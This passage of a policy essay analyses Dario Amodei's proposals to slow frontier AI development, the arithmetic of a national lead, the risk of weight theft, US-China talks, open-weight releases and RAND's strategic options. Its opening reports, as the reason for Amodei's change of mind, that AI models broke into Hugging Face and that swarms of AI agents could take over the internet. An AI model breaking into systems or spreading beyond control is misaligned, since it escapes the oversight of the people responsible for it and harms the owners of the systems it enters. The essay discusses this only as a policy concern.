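Dario Amodei's proposals for "pacing the frontier" are the best-known attempt to find a speed between racing and pausing. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take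 over the entire internet.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
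3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but he calls current models a "gold mine".

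Bauschard reports that Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This limit is the same whether the leader pauses once or slows down gradually. If a leader is six months ahead and cuts its speed by a quarter while its rival continues as before, the rival catches up after 24 months. The leader has made 18 months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down has given it six extra months, the same as its original lead.

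The leader can gain more time if the rival depends on its work. Suppose China slows by half as much as America does, because Chinese companies have less to copy. In the same example, the rival would need 48 months to catch up and the leader would gain 12 extra months. This is the most favourable case for Amodei's plan, but it is hard to know in advance how much China depends on American work.

The year or two that Amodei wants is several times longer than the three-month lead visible in public models. Even if private models are further ahead, the leader would probably have to widen its lead before slowing down, or get China to slow down too. That is why his plan includes both export controls and negotiations.

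*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for American legislation. It covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. If all progress stopped during that time, the wait would use up about two-thirds to nearly all of a 93-day lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research, but the company would have to wait again after every large advance.

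None of the five principles mentions theft, although a risk assessment could easily include it. Theft matters a great deal to this strategy because a rival can more easily catch a slower leader by stealing a single file. Suppose a thief needs two months to copy a model and get it running. If the leader produces a better model every four months, the stolen one is soon out of date. If the leader has paused to make its model safe, the thief has the best model in the world and can start building the next one while the leader is still testing. A leader that slows down without good security may therefore lose both its model and the time it hoped to gain.

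Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees adds a small risk of theft, because a foreign intelligence agency could recruit or hack them. A company would have to vet and monitor them as it does its staff.

A slowdown could give security time to catch up. If automated researchers would otherwise arrive about six months before SL5, delaying them by a year would let SL5 arrive about six months before them. In this case, pacing and security support each other, provided that the leader has a year to spare and uses it both to slow down and to improve security.

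Critics have attacked Amodei's plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that America could win either by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan would harm both efforts. Inspections and a power to recall dangerous models don't suit a model that anyone can download and modify. But Leavy gives no reason to think that America would lose the race to superintelligence if its slowdown were smaller than its lead, and Amodei proposes only that kind of slowdown.

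President Trump rejected a slowdown in September for a similar reason. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). This assumes the winner can keep what it has won, which the risk of theft calls into question.

Others think Amodei asks for too little, or that he is the wrong person to be asking. Puel calls Anthropic's first unilateral steps modest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A rule that froze the companies' ranking would benefit the leader, which is a reason to have legislators set the pace. Amodei does call for legislation in his November essay.

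Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. He objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race. In his view, the safety standards it sets are still far too low to justify that. Amodei says a company can influence its competitors more when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

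Trying to stay ahead could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Amodei thinks the lead allows America to be careful, but Chinese leaders may see it as a reason to act before it grows, even if America is using part of it to work on safety.

### Agree on limits with China

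If both countries slowed down, neither would have to give up any of its lead to gain the extra time. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. But he has also said that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay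 involved in military decisions.

None of this limits how capable a model either country may build. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how even the military promise would work. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). China's short official record of the meeting adds little. A few days earlier, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, had warned that AI could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. The Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

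These statements are evidence that China may be willing to discuss the subject, but very weak evidence that it would accept a limit. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged in September that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident, and the Shenzhen meeting doesn't contradict that.

America and China may find it harder to agree on terms than to agree to talk. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America would have to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a deal that binds both. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls that hold it back, which may be a condition China would refuse. America could bargain with the controls, but only if it were willing to relax some of them in return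 for limits it could check.

In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo, propose solving this problem by giving up the lead. In their scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the best. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI chips. Spies would have no secret research methods left to steal, and China would no longer have the grievance of being in second place.

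But the plan requires the leader to accept from the start the equality that theft threatens to impose on it, which is a lot to ask of a government that believes winning in AI decides the wider contest. The threat to the chips must also be believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, expresses doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

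An agreed limit makes theft less damaging. If nobody may build beyond a certain level, a thief can steal a model at that level but nothing better. The thief might then use the stolen model in a secret project to go further. Inspectors would be unlikely to find the copied file, which fits on a few disks, but they would have a better chance of finding the data centres that such a project needs. An agreement therefore depends more on counting chips accurately than on securing the model weights perfectly.

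Theft could even give America and China something to agree on. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory study for RAND, finds that shared dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperating to limit that spread. Each country would like to have the other's best model, but neither wants a terrorist group to have one. They might agree to protect their models against such groups long before they agreed to stop spying on each other.

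### Publish the weights

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the risk of theft to argue for releasing models openly. His letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Meta's largest open-weight model to that point, responded to people who wanted to keep models closed so that China could not get them. He argued that this wouldn't work, because America's adversaries are excellent spies, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from being able to prevent such theft. He added that if every model were closed, the best ones would end up with a few big companies and hostile governments, while startups, universities and small businesses went without.

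Meta has since become more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta did not release the weights of its new model, Muse Spark. By December, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. Meta no longer acts consistently on the argument it made in 2024, but it had commercial reasons to change course as well, so the change doesn't refute the argument.

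Zuckerberg's premise about security is close to what Harjas and the Harris brothers believe, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, including the wish to steal the next one. So even a certain theft would leave the model with two governments, while a release would let everyone use it, including criminals who could never have carried out an SL4 operation. The argument also assumes that a theft happens soon. If a spy would need a year to get the weights, publishing them today lets the rival have them a year earlier.

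These objections matter little for a model without dangerous abilities, and Amodei accepts this. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he said he had never wanted to ban open-weight models and called harmless ones a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's, and he thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

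His second fear is misuse. He thinks open weights may be worse in this respect, because the developer permanently loses control of them, as it would after a theft. Supporters of open models reply that wide access also helps defenders. Amodei doubts this for biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would work only if China took part, and he thinks it might, because China has no interest in helping anyone make biological weapons. Testing avoids the dispute over whether openness is good in general, but it does little against theft, since a thief can take a model that failed the test as easily as one that passed.

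The case for openness is more persuasive when the goal is influence. Leavy reports that people downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, three billion times in six months, and argues that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese AI. An American company could compete for these users by publishing models only after Chinese companies had released equally capable ones. That would give away almost nothing a thief would want, but the company would still have the hard problem of guarding its newest model and its unpublished methods.

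### Keep several options open

Each of these courses could be a mistake if its assumptions are wrong. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, recommends that America prepare for several of them instead of committing to one. Clark (2026) describes this "Freedom of Action" strategy in *Import AI 473*. It has four parts: investing in AI safety and in ways to share AI's benefits; building the means to monitor AI at home and abroad and to verify agreements; reforming the national security agencies; and helping citizens, companies and governments cope with crises.

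RAND distinguishes seven strategies that America might eventually adopt. Theft would affect them very differently, but the effects in the last column are inferences, not RAND's own assessment.

| Strategy | What America would do | What theft would change |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress other countries' projects | Could defeat it, if the thief has enough chips |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China | Little between members, more if an outsider steals |
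| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, release models in stages and get ready for accidents | Models could spread before people are ready for them |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | A stolen model could be the start of a secret project |
| Deterrence | Stop its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign projects | A thief could continue from the point where America stopped |
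| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails | Little |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe | Rivals would share in each advance they managed to steal |

The best strategy depends on five things nobody yet knows: how soon AI's dangers will outweigh its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one of them can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a determined rival's programme. Theft most directly affects whether a country can gain a decisive advantage. RAND notes that if the spread of the technology makes such an advantage impossible, no single country can use AI to dictate terms to the world. A government that expected this outcome would have much less reason to choose dominance and more reason to choose one of the cooperative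 strategies.

On this view, good security is worth paying for even if America never races. A country whose weights are secure can still race, pause, bargain with its lead or publish the model later. Theft or publication of the weights permanently removes some of those options. A leader therefore has a reason to invest in security before deciding whether to race.

Flexibility has drawbacks, though. Clark thinks the main lesson is that America must spend a lot of money, and that its present policy looks more like acceleration. Some preparations also undermine others. Tools for destroying a foreign AI project would make a rival less willing to let inspectors in, and a rival can't easily tell a country that is keeping dominance as an option from one that has already chosen it. Some options expire sooner than others. An agreement is easiest to check before either side has AI that can do research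 by itself, and a lead is useful for safety work only until someone steals it or catches up. A government that waits for certainty may therefore have no option left but acceleration.

In an earlier RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise America neither to try to win the race nor to restrict its pace. They want it to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever happens, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy depends less on keeping the weights secure than any of the other courses do, because repaired software and working defences are still useful after a theft. But it depends more on defence keeping up with attack. If a rival with a stolen model could invent new attacks faster than America could repair its power grids and weapons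 systems, resilience would help for a while but would not be enough.
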